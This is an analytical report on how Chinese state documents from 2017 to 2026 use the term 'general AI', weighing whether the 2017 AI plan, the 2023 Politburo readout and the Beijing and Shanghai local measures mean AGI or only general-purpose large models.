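# AGI in Chinese state planning: official goals, timelines and statements, 2017–2026

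## What does "general AI" mean in Chinese documents, and which documents count?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which Chinese companies often write as "ASI", is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, an essay for his newsletter *High Capacity*, quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as saying that AGI has human-level general cognitive abilities, while superintelligence surpasses people and keeps improving itself. A large model (大模型) is an AI model trained on a broad mass of data, such as the language models behind chatbots. Large models are already on sale, but people disagree about whether they lead to AGI, and how soon.

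The phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), or "general AI", has appeared in Chinese national plans since 2017 and more often since 2023. Some analysts take it to mean AGI and conclude that China's leaders have set out to build it. Others take it to mean "general-purpose AI", software with many uses, and conclude that the leaders are pursuing an ordinary industrial policy despite its ambitious name. The question also matters outside China because, in Chan's account, the fear that China might reach AGI first became a key rationale for American export controls on advanced AI chips.

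### What each kind of document commits

The Communist Party, under Xi Jinping, decides the direction of policy, and the government carries it out. At the top of the Party sits the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the leaders' wishes into national plans, and ministries, provinces and cities turn the plans into programmes. The phrase "general AI" can turn up at any of these levels, with very different consequences. In rough order, from the texts that bind officials most to those that bind nobody, they are:

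| Text | Who writes it, and for whom | What it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan | The central government, with the legislature's approval, for the whole state | Priorities for five years, with numerical targets for some of them |
| State Council plan or opinion | The cabinet, for every ministry and province | An instruction to implement, often with dated targets; the money comes later |
| Government Work Report | The premier, for the legislature | Priorities for one year |
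| Ministry call | One ministry, for companies and laboratories | Support for the projects it selects |
| City or provincial measures | A local government, for its own bureaus and companies | Subsidies, computing power, data |
| Politburo readout | The Party leadership, for all officials | Political direction, without sums or deadlines |
| Study-session readout | Xi, for the Politburo and the officials below it | A signal of what the leaders care about |
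| State-media commentary | Party and state newspapers, for officials and the public | Nothing |

A Politburo statement carries more political weight than anything a ministry writes, but lower-level officials have to work out what it requires of them. In April 2023 the Politburo said that importance should be attached to general AI. Within weeks, Beijing's city government had published two documents on the subject that provided for subsidies, pooled computing power and shared data, according to Fynn Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI.

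The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also responded, but more modestly than the Politburo's sentence suggested. The "Skeptic" in *An anon asks the question*, a debate staged by the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, says the ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces. The projects the ministry described were to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

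State Council plans have more force on paper. The State Council sent *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) to every ministry and provincial government with a cover notice requesting that they "carefully implement" it. MIIT then wrote an action plan for 2018–2020 that focused on using AI in manufacturing, according to the *Translation* by DigiChina, a project at Stanford University. ChinaTalk's sceptic puts spending on the "AI megaproject" of those years at only about $300 million, spread over dozens of research projects. DigiChina's four translators of the 2017 plan disagreed about what kind of text it was, offering three views, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*. One was that the plan was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot"; another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters.

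People also disagree about how binding a five-year plan is. A participant in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a LessWrong forum thread, argued that such plans usually shape the promotion of provincial leaders, so a mention there commits resources in a way the 2017 plan did not. The poster offered no evidence for this. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society takes nearly the opposite view in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan for 2026–2030. He writes that five-year plans long ago gave way to high-level guidance. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that the new plan has many aspirations but few specifics. Both positions may hold for different parts of the same plan, because a superior can judge a provincial governor against a number but hardly against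 an instruction to "explore" something.

Johanna Costigan, an independent writer and one of the forum's editors, draws more from comparing two documents from the same month. The five-year plan mentions general AI, but the 2026 Government Work Report does not. She infers that officials regard it as a longer-term goal, worth noting but not pressing enough for the year's agenda. This is a sensible use of the hierarchy, although absence from one annual report is weak evidence by itself.

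It is easy to give collective study sessions too much weight. At each one, an outside expert lectures the Politburo on one subject and Xi gives a speech. CSIS's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2025), an annotated text of one such session, says only that they "can signal" which issues the leadership considers important. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of an earlier session cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says they also send signals to lower officials and help forge consensus. The Politburo has held two sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025, and CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) notes that there were none in between. The April 2023 meeting was a regular policy meeting, so its sentence on general AI is part of a policy statement rather than the product of a study session. Chan at one point mistakenly calls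 the 2023 meeting a study session.

Newspaper commentary is at the bottom of the list and is not binding on anyone. It still matters, because ChinaTalk's sceptic is right that Party and state newspapers tend to publish explanations after a big announcement from the leadership. The two official-press definitions of general AI that foreign analysts rely on both come from such commentary.

### Two translations of one phrase

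William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two CSET analysts of Chinese science, told Mercy Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that the Chinese term for general AI originated as an equivalent of "AGI". Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who spent years in China, popularised the English term in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel later said that he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang say that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the two terms interchangeable. Chinese authors often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. One example is *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey in a Chinese automation journal.

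This is strong evidence of what researchers mean but weaker evidence of what officials mean, because officials can borrow a scientist's term and apply it to whatever has just caught their attention. In April 2023 that was ChatGPT, then only a few months old, and the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate suspects that the Politburo had language models in mind. The believer fairly replies that everyone discussing ChatGPT that spring was also discussing human-level AI, so the leaders could hardly have chosen the phrase without knowing its broader meaning.

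The everyday meaning of 通用 is "general-purpose", which favours the modest translation. In February 2025 Gao Wen, head of Pengcheng Laboratory and a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that AI has the typical features of a general-purpose technology (通用技术); Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology site, carries the text. That phrase does not imply human-level machines. Gao used a different term, "strong AI", for those. ChinaTalk quotes the same article on a transition from "weak AI to strong AI", and four years earlier he co-wrote, with Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on the dangers of AGI whose Chinese title uses "strong AI" (强人工智能).

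Costigan reads the phrase in the five-year plan in this modest sense. In her view, 通用 describes the uses of the tool, whereas American definitions of AGI describe a human-like mind. Triolo, in the same forum, translates the same clause as "artificial general intelligence" without comment. Heide's footnote lists three possible translations ("artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence") and leaves the choice to context. The translation can change what a reader concludes, as it did in the LessWrong thread. The original poster first announced that the Party had declared AGI a goal. Another reader then pointed to an article whose title denies that the 2017 plan set a goal of building AGI. The article argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation, and the poster conceded that this changed things.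 The reader who cited the article added that the phrase could still refer to something like AGI in some contexts.

The phrase is unclear in Chinese too, so even a perfect translation would not remove the difficulty. In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, a 2024 philosophical article on the "general" in general AI, Yan writes that the word can stress either that a system is not confined to one field or that it resembles human intelligence. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, also from 2024, Liu complains that technical writers have no consistent definition or measure of general AI and that promoters oversell it, and urges policymakers to examine each use of the term carefully.

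Two newspaper definitions come closest to an official answer. Heide cites one from the *Economic Daily*, a state-run paper that explains the Party's economic policy. The paper quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined general AI as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". The definition sets no level of ability, human or otherwise. Although autonomy and creativity sound like more than a chatbot, an enthusiastic editor in 2023 could have believed that the newest language models already had all four qualities.

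The 2023 *People's Daily* article, which Chan translates, gives a fuller but no less ambiguous definition. It divides AI into a specialised kind, which uses a particular set of algorithms to complete specific tasks, and a general kind, "also known as strong AI", which can reason from one case to others as a person does. It then gives a less ambitious example, in which general AI can take in and combine text, images and speech, and can draw on related experience to solve a new problem creatively. The term "strong AI" and the comparison with people support reading the phrase as AGI, but the example also allows it to mean general-purpose AI, since a model that handles several kinds of data would largely satisfy it.

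Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic both treat the article as a correction. On their reading, the Politburo's phrase meant general as opposed to specialised AI, and so did not refer to machines that outthink people. A 2018 lecture on AI makes this harder to accept. The computer scientist Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave it to the standing committee of China's legislature. In the lecture, translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018), he drew the same line between specialised and general AI, and described the general kind as "strong AI, multi-domain intelligence". His model for it was the human brain, which he praised for drawing inferences from one case to others, an image much like the one the newspaper used five years later. Tan contrasted general with specialised AI while still calling all-around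 human-level intelligence in machines the "grand ultimate goal" of the field.

He also told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase and had a long way to go, and he warned against expecting it very quickly. The *People's Daily* article also placed it in its "early stages". Read alongside Tan's lecture, the newspaper's definition looks more like a textbook account of something scientists want and do not yet have than a denial that general AI means AGI.

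Officials often use the phrase more loosely than that. In April 2025 CCID, a research institute under MIIT, produced slides on the "general AI industry" (赛迪智库, 2025). The slides opened with the size of the world market for large language models, so "general AI" here plainly meant products already on sale rather than AGI.

Arguments for the larger meaning can also err by finding AGI where the phrase is absent. The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 essay *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI has moved since 2017 from an implicit aim to an explicit policy goal. Part of its evidence is a June 2025 MIIT meeting at which officials called for a coordinated approach to "general large models" (通用大模型) and "industry-specific large models". Paired with "industry-specific", "general" can only mean "not built for one industry", yet the essay concludes from the meeting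 that AGI was now part of national industrial strategy. It also says that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used". If every large model and every call for frontier research counts as AGI policy, no Chinese AI document could count against the claim. The essay's evidence from city governments and research institutes is stronger, because they do use the phrase, sometimes for work that goes well beyond current models.

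### How to tell which sense a passage carries

Replacing "general AI" with "large model" usually shows which meaning is intended. If the sentence still makes sense, nothing in the passage requires AGI. If it doesn't, signs that the passage means AGI include comparisons with people, the terms "AGI" or "strong AI", and discussion of losing control of the system. The work ordered in the passage is another clue. Subsidised chips and hospital trials suggest current models, while research into untried designs suggests a system that doesn't exist yet.

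In measures published in May 2023, which the Jamestown essay quotes, Beijing's city government undertakes to explore "new paths" to general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied AI, which acts through a physical body, and brain-inspired AI, which is modelled on the brain. "General AI" probably means AGI here, or something near it, though the clause does not compare it with human ability. "Large model" does not fit, because the city's companies were already making large models and the same measures support research on them under their own name. The clause also describes basic research, which Heide summarises as work on alternative paradigms for developing general AI. In most of the rest of the document, "large model" could replace "general AI". Chan finds that "AI" and "AGI" are almost interchangeable in it, and that the city offers the same support for computing power, data and applications that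 any AI policy would. Since one document can use the phrase in both senses, counting how often it occurs is of little use.

### Near, distant or rhetorical

Suppose China's leaders believe AGI is near. They would want it in the Government Work Report as well as the five-year plan, since a goal a few years off cannot wait for the next planning cycle. They would set dates for what AI should be able to do, as well as for how widely people should use it. They would fund a few very large computing clusters and write rules to guard the strongest models and prepare for loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The Jamestown essay comes closest to this reading, since it holds that the Party now regards AGI breakthroughs as attainable and gives them top priority.

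Chan proposes three signs that a state is rushing to build AGI: it would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to centralise computing power, and press developers to stop releasing their models openly. He saw none of them in February 2026, but the third has since become less clear. Although heads of Chinese laboratories whom the Asia Society met at the World AI Conference in 2026 reported no government pressure to close their models, the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) also mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. Chan's evidence counts against a rush but leaves the other possibilities open, because all three signs measure haste. A government that expected AGI in twenty years, and badly wanted it, might still protect its own chip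 industry and let its companies publish their models in the meantime.

If the leaders think AGI is real but distant, general AI should appear in research clauses and long-range plans but not in annual plans, the pattern Costigan observed in 2026. Nobody would predict when it will arrive. The state would pay modest sums over a long period to laboratories trying several approaches, including some that don't involve language models. Regulators would study loss of control, and perhaps write principles about it, but wouldn't delay any product because of it.

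On the rhetorical reading, "general AI" is a fashionable name for ordinary AI policy. Chan leans towards this reading, arguing that policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. If it is right, the phrase should pass the substitution test nearly everywhere, and its use should rise and fall with fashion. Target dates would be for adoption, funding would still go to data centres and industrial applications, and rules would address existing harms such as fraud and forbidden content.

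Different parts of the state may also hold different views. ChinaTalk calls the Chinese scene a patchwork, with founders who dream of AGI and officials who want practical results. A city that hosts a brain-inspired AI institute has more reason to take AGI seriously than a manufacturing ministry does. The distant and rhetorical readings are the hardest to tell apart, because under either one we would expect officials to give no dates and launch no crash programme. The smaller signs that could separate them are whether research with no product in sight keeps getting funded and whether officials write rules for dangers that no current model poses.

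## How did general AI enter national policy between 2017 and 2023?

National planners used the phrase "general AI" in July 2017, in a list of research topics deep in a long plan. Almost six years later, the Politburo devoted a sentence to it in a statement about the economy. Arguments that China decided early to build AGI usually start from one or both of these short passages.

### The 2017 AI plan

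Chan links the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the "2017 AI plan" from here on) to the shock of AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had beaten a champion at the board game Go the year before. In the plan the State Council conceded that China still trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It then set goals for three dates, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives in English:

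| By | China's standing | Research | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's advanced countries overall | Important progress in theory and core technology | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and in AI that learns autonomously | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
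| 2030 | World-leading overall, and a main centre of AI innovation | Major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Related industries are those whose growth the planners expected AI to drive. A trillion yuan was worth roughly $150 billion in 2017. DigiChina translates the 2030 goal as making China "the world's primary AI innovation center". But Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "major" as well as "primary", so the planners may have meant one leading centre among several.

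These targets compare China with other countries or put a value on an industry, but they don't specify what an AI system should be able to do by 2030. The closest to a technical target is the 2025 goal of breakthroughs in autonomous learning, which is loose enough for many kinds of system to meet. China could have reached every industry value in the table with the products that had priority in those years, which the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate lists as facial recognition, surveillance tools, self-driving cars and industrial automation.

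The plan mentions general AI in a box headed "Basic theories", in its section on research tasks. The box has eight numbered fields, and under the first, "big data intelligence", the State Council names five topics. The last of these is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories". The other four are methods that combine data with human knowledge, computing built around language and images, deep reasoning and "creative" AI, and decision-making on incomplete information. The phrase 通用人工智能 ("general AI") appears nowhere else in the Chinese text. Readers of the English version could miss it, because DigiChina translated the topic as "common AI data models".

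In his Jamestown Foundation essay on AGI in Chinese strategy, Matthew Johnson reads this line together with the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". He concludes that the State Council had made generalisable intelligence "a core research target and policy horizon". Chan says the plan mentions general AI only once, in passing.

The text supports Chan more than Johnson. General AI is missing from the targets for all three dates, including the list of fields in which China was to make breakthroughs by 2030, and from the description of the major science project at the centre of the plan. That project did cover big data intelligence, so a team working on general AI could have applied for money under that heading, but the State Council did not instruct officials to look for such a team. The passage on generalisation is weak evidence for Johnson, because in machine learning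 a system generalises if it can handle examples that were not in its training data, as a decent spam filter can.

Other parts of the plan would have supported Johnson's case better. The State Council asks for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level. This resembles AGI, but the matching entry in the box describes research on systems with a "human in the loop" and on cooperation between brains and machines, so a person is part of the system that is supposed to exceed human intelligence. The passages on brain-inspired computing are stronger evidence. In them the planners ask for systems capable of common-sense reasoning and "intelligence growth", and for basic research that might change the paradigm of AI. They evidently hoped for machines with much broader abilities than those of 2017. But they did not group these hopes under the name "general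 AI" or set a date for them, which fits a distant ambition better than an imminent one.

Johnson also writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term 通用人工智能. This is wrong, since the term is in the 2017 plan and he quotes it earlier in the essay. He may mean only that the term had no weight in policy at the time, but then he agrees with Chan. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), a consultancy briefing, similarly calls the new five-year plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This is true only if the 2017 phrase meant something other than AGI, or if a topic in a research box is too minor to count as a mention.

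The plan wasn't funded or run like a crash programme either. The State Council set no overall budget and told officials to make full use of existing funds and research bases, raise government spending and attract private capital. It invoked the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big undertakings, a phrase that recalls China's nuclear and space programmes. But under a principle it called "market-led", it left companies the main role in choosing technical routes. If the government had decided to build AGI, it would probably have wanted more say in that choice.

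The planners told regulators to focus on AI's dangers to jobs in the near term and to social ethics in the long term. They also promised to study "major international common problems" such as 机器人异化, which DigiChina's translators rendered as "robot alienation". Commenters discussed what the term meant in a LessWrong thread, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (fortyeridania, 2017). Wei Dai, who had retranslated the plan's safety section for the thread, explained that 异化 usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation but literally combines "different" and "transform". He guessed that the drafters meant robots developing values out of line with human ones. Another commenter passed on a friend's suggestion that the term referred to workers losing their jobs to robots.

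Wei Dai guessed that the term refers to machines escaping human intentions, which would mean that someone involved in drafting a State Council plan was already thinking about that risk. He found few other uses of the expression online. The plan pairs the term with "safety supervision", which fits his reading slightly better than the one about jobs, but it doesn't define the two-character term, so what the drafters feared remains unclear.

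### From a research topic to a Politburo sentence

Officials used the phrase occasionally over the next five years. In 2020 the science and education ministries backed a new research institute in Beijing with "general AI" in its name. Irene and Westgarth collect some lesser examples in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, a 2023 issue of the ChinaTalk newsletter. In 2019 the newspaper of China's top prosecutors ran an opinion article on who bears criminal responsibility for the acts of "AGI robots". Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021. In 2022 a district of Hangzhou published a flattering profile of a start-up founder who dreamed of changing the world with AGI.

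An opinion article, a local construction project and a piece of district publicity are too little evidence for the newsletter's conclusion that Chinese officials had embraced the term "wholesale". Heide, writing in the same year, judged that general AI had not until then been an explicit priority for Chinese policymakers, and that the 2017 AI plan and its successors rarely mentioned general systems. The scattered uses do show that the phrase was respectable in official circles before ChatGPT existed, so the Politburo did not have to invent it or borrow it from American companies when it used the phrase in 2023.

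OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following April the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba, NetEase and SenseTime had all launched services of the same kind, according to Jiang and Feng, in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, an article for the *South China Morning Post*. On Friday 28 April 2023 the Politburo held its quarterly meeting on the economy, and the readout contained this sentence:

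要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险。

The Politburo called for attaching importance to developing general AI, creating an ecosystem for innovation, and attaching importance to preventing risks. Jiang and Feng report that no earlier Politburo statement had mentioned AGI, and Heide found no earlier readout promoting general AI.

General AI was one of many topics the leaders discussed. In Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the fuller of the news agency's two English versions, they describe an economy recovering from the pandemic but still short of demand. General AI comes at the end of a paragraph on modernising industry and finding new sources of growth, right after a call for China to extend its lead in electric vehicles, with more charging points, more energy storage and a renovated power grid. The leaders then turn to consumer spending and tourism, and later to unfinished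 housing, local government debt, jobs for graduates and the summer electricity supply.

The items around it in the readout suggest that the leaders saw general AI as a promising industry. If they had expected machines to match people within a few years, they would have had reason to link AI to defence or employment, but the readout discusses jobs for graduates without mentioning AI. The sentence on electric vehicles is also more practical, with three things to build, whereas officials had to decide for themselves what an "ecosystem for innovation" in AI required. Elsewhere in the readout, the Politburo encourages leading "platform companies", China's big internet firms, to explore and innovate. Alibaba was both a platform company and a developer of language models, so this line may well have mattered as much to AI as the sentence about AI itself, though the leaders did not connect the two.

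Xinhua attributes the sentence to the Politburo meeting and does not present it as a quotation from Xi. ChinaTalk's newsletter therefore overstated his part when it called the sentence apparently the first use of "AGI" in a statement attributed to Xi himself. He did chair the meeting, and nothing important goes into a Politburo readout against his wishes. The meeting was not a study session, so it had no expert lecture that might have shown what kind of AI the members had been hearing about. Johnson's essay omits the meeting, even though it produced the most senior official use of the phrase up to that time and would have supported his argument better than the research box of 2017.

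The final words about preventing risks are a stock expression in Chinese economic policy, and the leaders use nearly the same words about small banks and insurers in the same readout. The newsletter teasingly put the words about AI under the heading "Is Xi a Doomer?", but the dangers regulators were working on that month concerned what chatbots might write. Jiang and Feng describe draft rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, that would require developers to submit their products to a security assessment before public release, in order to keep out forbidden material such as pornography or calls to subvert the state. Baidu had shown a first version of its chatbot in March 2023, and ChinaTalk says the company then waited months for the final rules and a licence before it could open the service to everyone. The Politburo may also have had graver dangers in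 mind, but its wording is equally consistent with a concern only about censorship.

State media translated the term into English in different ways. Xinhua used "artificial general intelligence" in both its fuller report and a shorter version from the day after the meeting, *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023). The state broadcaster CGTN used "general artificial intelligence" in *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), although it credited Xinhua for some of its material. Neither outlet used "general-purpose AI", the translation that would best support the modest reading. This slightly favours the AGI reading, since Xinhua publishes the leadership's readouts and its translators know that foreign governments will study them. But the translators may have just used the standard English equivalent, and their wording is poor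 evidence of what two dozen politicians had discussed.

The 2017 AI plan used "general AI" in a narrower sense than the Politburo did in spring 2023. The plan's topic was mathematical theories of general AI, a research subject with no associated product, so "large models" could not replace the phrase there. The Politburo, a far more powerful body than the plan's sponsor, used the phrase without that scientific context. With "large models" in place of "general AI", its sentence would be ordinary industrial policy for the time.

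### What officials and investors took the sentence to mean

*政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), a stockbroker's research note published the day of the meeting, defines general AI as machines that think like people and, like people, do many kinds of work. It predicts strong policy support for the technology and recommends seven markets to watch: smart cars, homes, appliances, buildings, medical care, elderly care and education. The analysts reasoned that factories, devices and suppliers would increasingly work as connected chains, which would need AI with more than a single use. The note has no official standing, but it shows how easily a reader in China could accept the ambitious definition of general AI and still expect it to improve ordinary products such as household appliances.

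The *People's Daily* definition that later guided officials was similarly broad, and Beijing's city government acted before the definition appeared. MIIT's funding round was the clearest response from a national ministry.

ChinaTalk's sceptic emphasises that the ministry grouped general AI with the metaverse in that round. The grouping is evidence against urgency, because a ministry that thought AGI was close would hardly have given it the same standing as virtual worlds. But it doesn't show that the ministry considered general AI a passing fashion. The round also covered brain–computer interfaces and humanoid robots, which are serious technologies with long development times, and the ministry might have put AGI beside them because it considered all of them promising but immature.

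A data centre with the call's 1,024 GPUs would let a team train modest language models or test new methods, but it would not let China compete to build the world's most capable systems. ChinaTalk gives neither the number of projects nor the total budget, so the figure indicates only what the ministry expected of a single project. Officials also chose it in 2023, before they could know how large American clusters would be in early 2025. Even so, the ministry had responded to the Politburo's sentence by supporting general AI as one emerging industry among several.

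The Politburo seems not to have used the phrase "general AI" regularly. On 25 April 2025 it held both an economic meeting and a study session on AI. Xinhua's readout of the economic meeting reports a call to speed up "AI Plus", the programme for spreading AI through the economy, but its passage on industry does not mention general AI. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the study session found no mention of general-purpose AI, AGI, large language models or agents in that readout. The absence of AGI cannot show that China's leaders had lost interest in it, because language models were absent too, and the leaders plainly had not lost interest in those a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had made headlines around the world with one.

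## What did Beijing, Shanghai and other local governments commit to?

Beijing's city government promised to back a rival to ChatGPT before the Politburo said anything about general AI. In February 2023, the city's economy and information technology bureau published a white paper on the AI industry. According to TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023), officials promised in it to "support leading enterprises to create a large model that is benchmarked against ChatGPT". Three months later, after the Politburo had mentioned general AI in April, the city issued a fuller set of measures for the industry, with general AI in the title.

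### Which Beijing text is final

The document is called "Several Measures to Promote the Innovation and Development of General AI in Beijing" (北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施), and sources disagree about its date and status. China Justice Observer, a legal news site, says the city issued it on 23 May 2023, and Johnson's Jamestown essay gives the same date. China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reports that the city announced it on 30 May, at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference. AGORA's *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023), an entry in a policy database run from Georgetown University, lists it as proposed by the city on 30 May and not enacted.

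The label is wrong. The text beneath it matches the English version that Beijing Municipal Government (2023) published as policy, and city agencies later treated the measures as settled. CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024), a translation of a later plan, lists them among the documents the agencies mean to implement. Officials most likely signed the text on May 23 and announced it a week later, which would explain the two dates.

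The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, also describes a real draft, in which the city spoke of "grabbing and seizing" opportunities in language models and AGI. In that draft, the city planned enough computing power to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the variables that a model adjusts as it learns. GPT-3, the model originally behind ChatGPT, had about 175 billion, so the city was aiming for models roughly the size of one OpenAI had already built.

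### What the city promised

The final measures have 21 clauses in five parts, the first of which covers computing power. Heide notes that the city called the need "urgent" in one of its documents, and he thinks American export controls had probably made the shortage worse. To ease it quickly, officials would arrange a "compute partnership" between Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center. The two would pool their capacity and offer it at subsidised prices, apparently with priority for large-model teams based in the city. Officials would also build two public computing centres, manage the different clouds through one platform, and draw on capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei.

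The second part covers data. The city had admitted in the draft that good Chinese-language training text was scarce, and officials now planned to collect and clean such text, set up a platform where specialists could label it, and help companies trade data legally. Heide counts nine initial members in the accompanying "data partnership", including the Beijing Big Data Centre, and says the city would explore opening more of its own records to developers. The *South China Morning Post*'s analysts warned that censorship would hinder these plans by shrinking the supply of usable text.

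Four of the five research clauses in the third part explicitly concern large models. They cover training methods, tools for cleaning data, platforms for evaluating models, and software to make AI chips work together. The fifth, clause 11, covers "new paths" to general AI, including basic theory, embodied and brain-inspired systems, and general intelligent agents, which pursue goals by themselves.

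The fourth part lists six fields for using the technology: finance, government services, medicine, scientific research, self-driving cars and city management. Most of what the city wanted in these fields was ordinary software. In finance, it wanted help with risk control, investment advice and customer service. In government offices, it wanted systems that answer questions and handle applications.

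In the last part, on oversight, officials offered to help companies get through the security assessments and algorithm filings that national regulators require. Heide adds that models with "social mobilisation capabilities", or the ability to sway public opinion on a large scale, would have to pass such an assessment. He also found that the city wanted non-profit third parties to write the tests for models and favoured more work on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), or making a model do what people mean it to do. The phrase "intent alignment" is missing from the city's English version.

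Heide is right to find the interest in alignment notable, since few governments were using the word in 2023. The word doesn't show that the city feared losing control of a future system, because developers also align ordinary chatbots to make them follow instructions and avoid forbidden answers. None of the four oversight clauses would hold back a model for being too capable.

A companion document, the General AI Industry Innovation Partnership Plan, named companies to do much of the work. South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models* reports a first batch of 39 partners in five groups: computing power, data, models, applications and investment. Alibaba Cloud was one of two computing partners. Baidu, Alibaba and the security company 360 were among the model partners. Together they were to put more than ten language-model applications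 into commercial use each year.

*赋能千行百业 场景应用遍地开花* (Shen, 2023), a digest of press reports in a Foshan newspaper, lists some of the intended uses. The city would train models for 12345, its hotline for residents' complaints, and encourage banks to build an "all-round business assistant" for their staff. It would also reserve a block of computing power for teams training large models and start-ups adapting them. Shen also concedes that Chinese models still lagged behind GPT-4 in understanding, knowledge and the completeness of their answers. In this plan, the "general AI industry" evidently meant the companies that build language models, supply them or find customers for them.

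### The same measures under another title

The table applies the substitution test to the official English text of the city's measures, showing what would happen to each clause if the title said "large models".

| Clauses | Subject | Effect of the new title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial computing power for the "AGI sector" | One term to replace |
| 2–3 | Computing centres and a platform to manage them | None |
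| 4–6 | Training data and labelling | None |
| 7–10 | Algorithms, data tools, evaluation and chip software | None: all four already name large models |
| 11 | Theory of general AI, and "new paths" to it | The clause would have to go, or become one on alternatives to large models |
| 12–15 and 17 | Government services, medicine, research, finance, city management | One term to replace |
| 16 | Self-driving cars | One term to replace, though neither term fits |
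| 18–21 | Supervision, security, personal data, research ethics | None |

Thirteen clauses don't use the term, seven would need a change of wording, and only clause 11 would change in substance. In clause 16, the oddest, the city promises to support research on combining data from a car's different sensors, which is neither AGI nor a language model. The clause is listed under "general AI", which here means AI of any kind.

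Beijing officials did write such a policy under the other title. In May 2023 Zhongguancun Science City, the technology zone in the city's north-west, had its own measures for "large models", according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *ZGC Inno-tech Calls for Submission of Projects All over Globe for Competition* (2023).

The general AI measures were written to carry out a broader plan for 2023–2025, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023). City officials had circulated that plan for comment, apparently in April. The task list in their drafting note, *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, includes large models but not general AI. The note already contains the city's main economic target, a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan by 2025, or about $42 billion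 at the rate used in Jin's *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (2023). So the city did not arrive at that target by deciding to pursue AGI.

### Shanghai names five fields

Shanghai's officials wrote a similar policy that autumn, whose title refers to large models. Five city agencies signed the eleven-clause *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023) on 20 October, and the economy commission printed it on 7 November. Companies that rented computing power through the city's scheduling platform to develop large models could claim back up to 10% of the rent, depending on cluster size and results. The city also promised a centre for testing models, an alliance to share training text, and help with residence permits for scarce specialists. State-owned enterprises were to give preference to tested large-model products.

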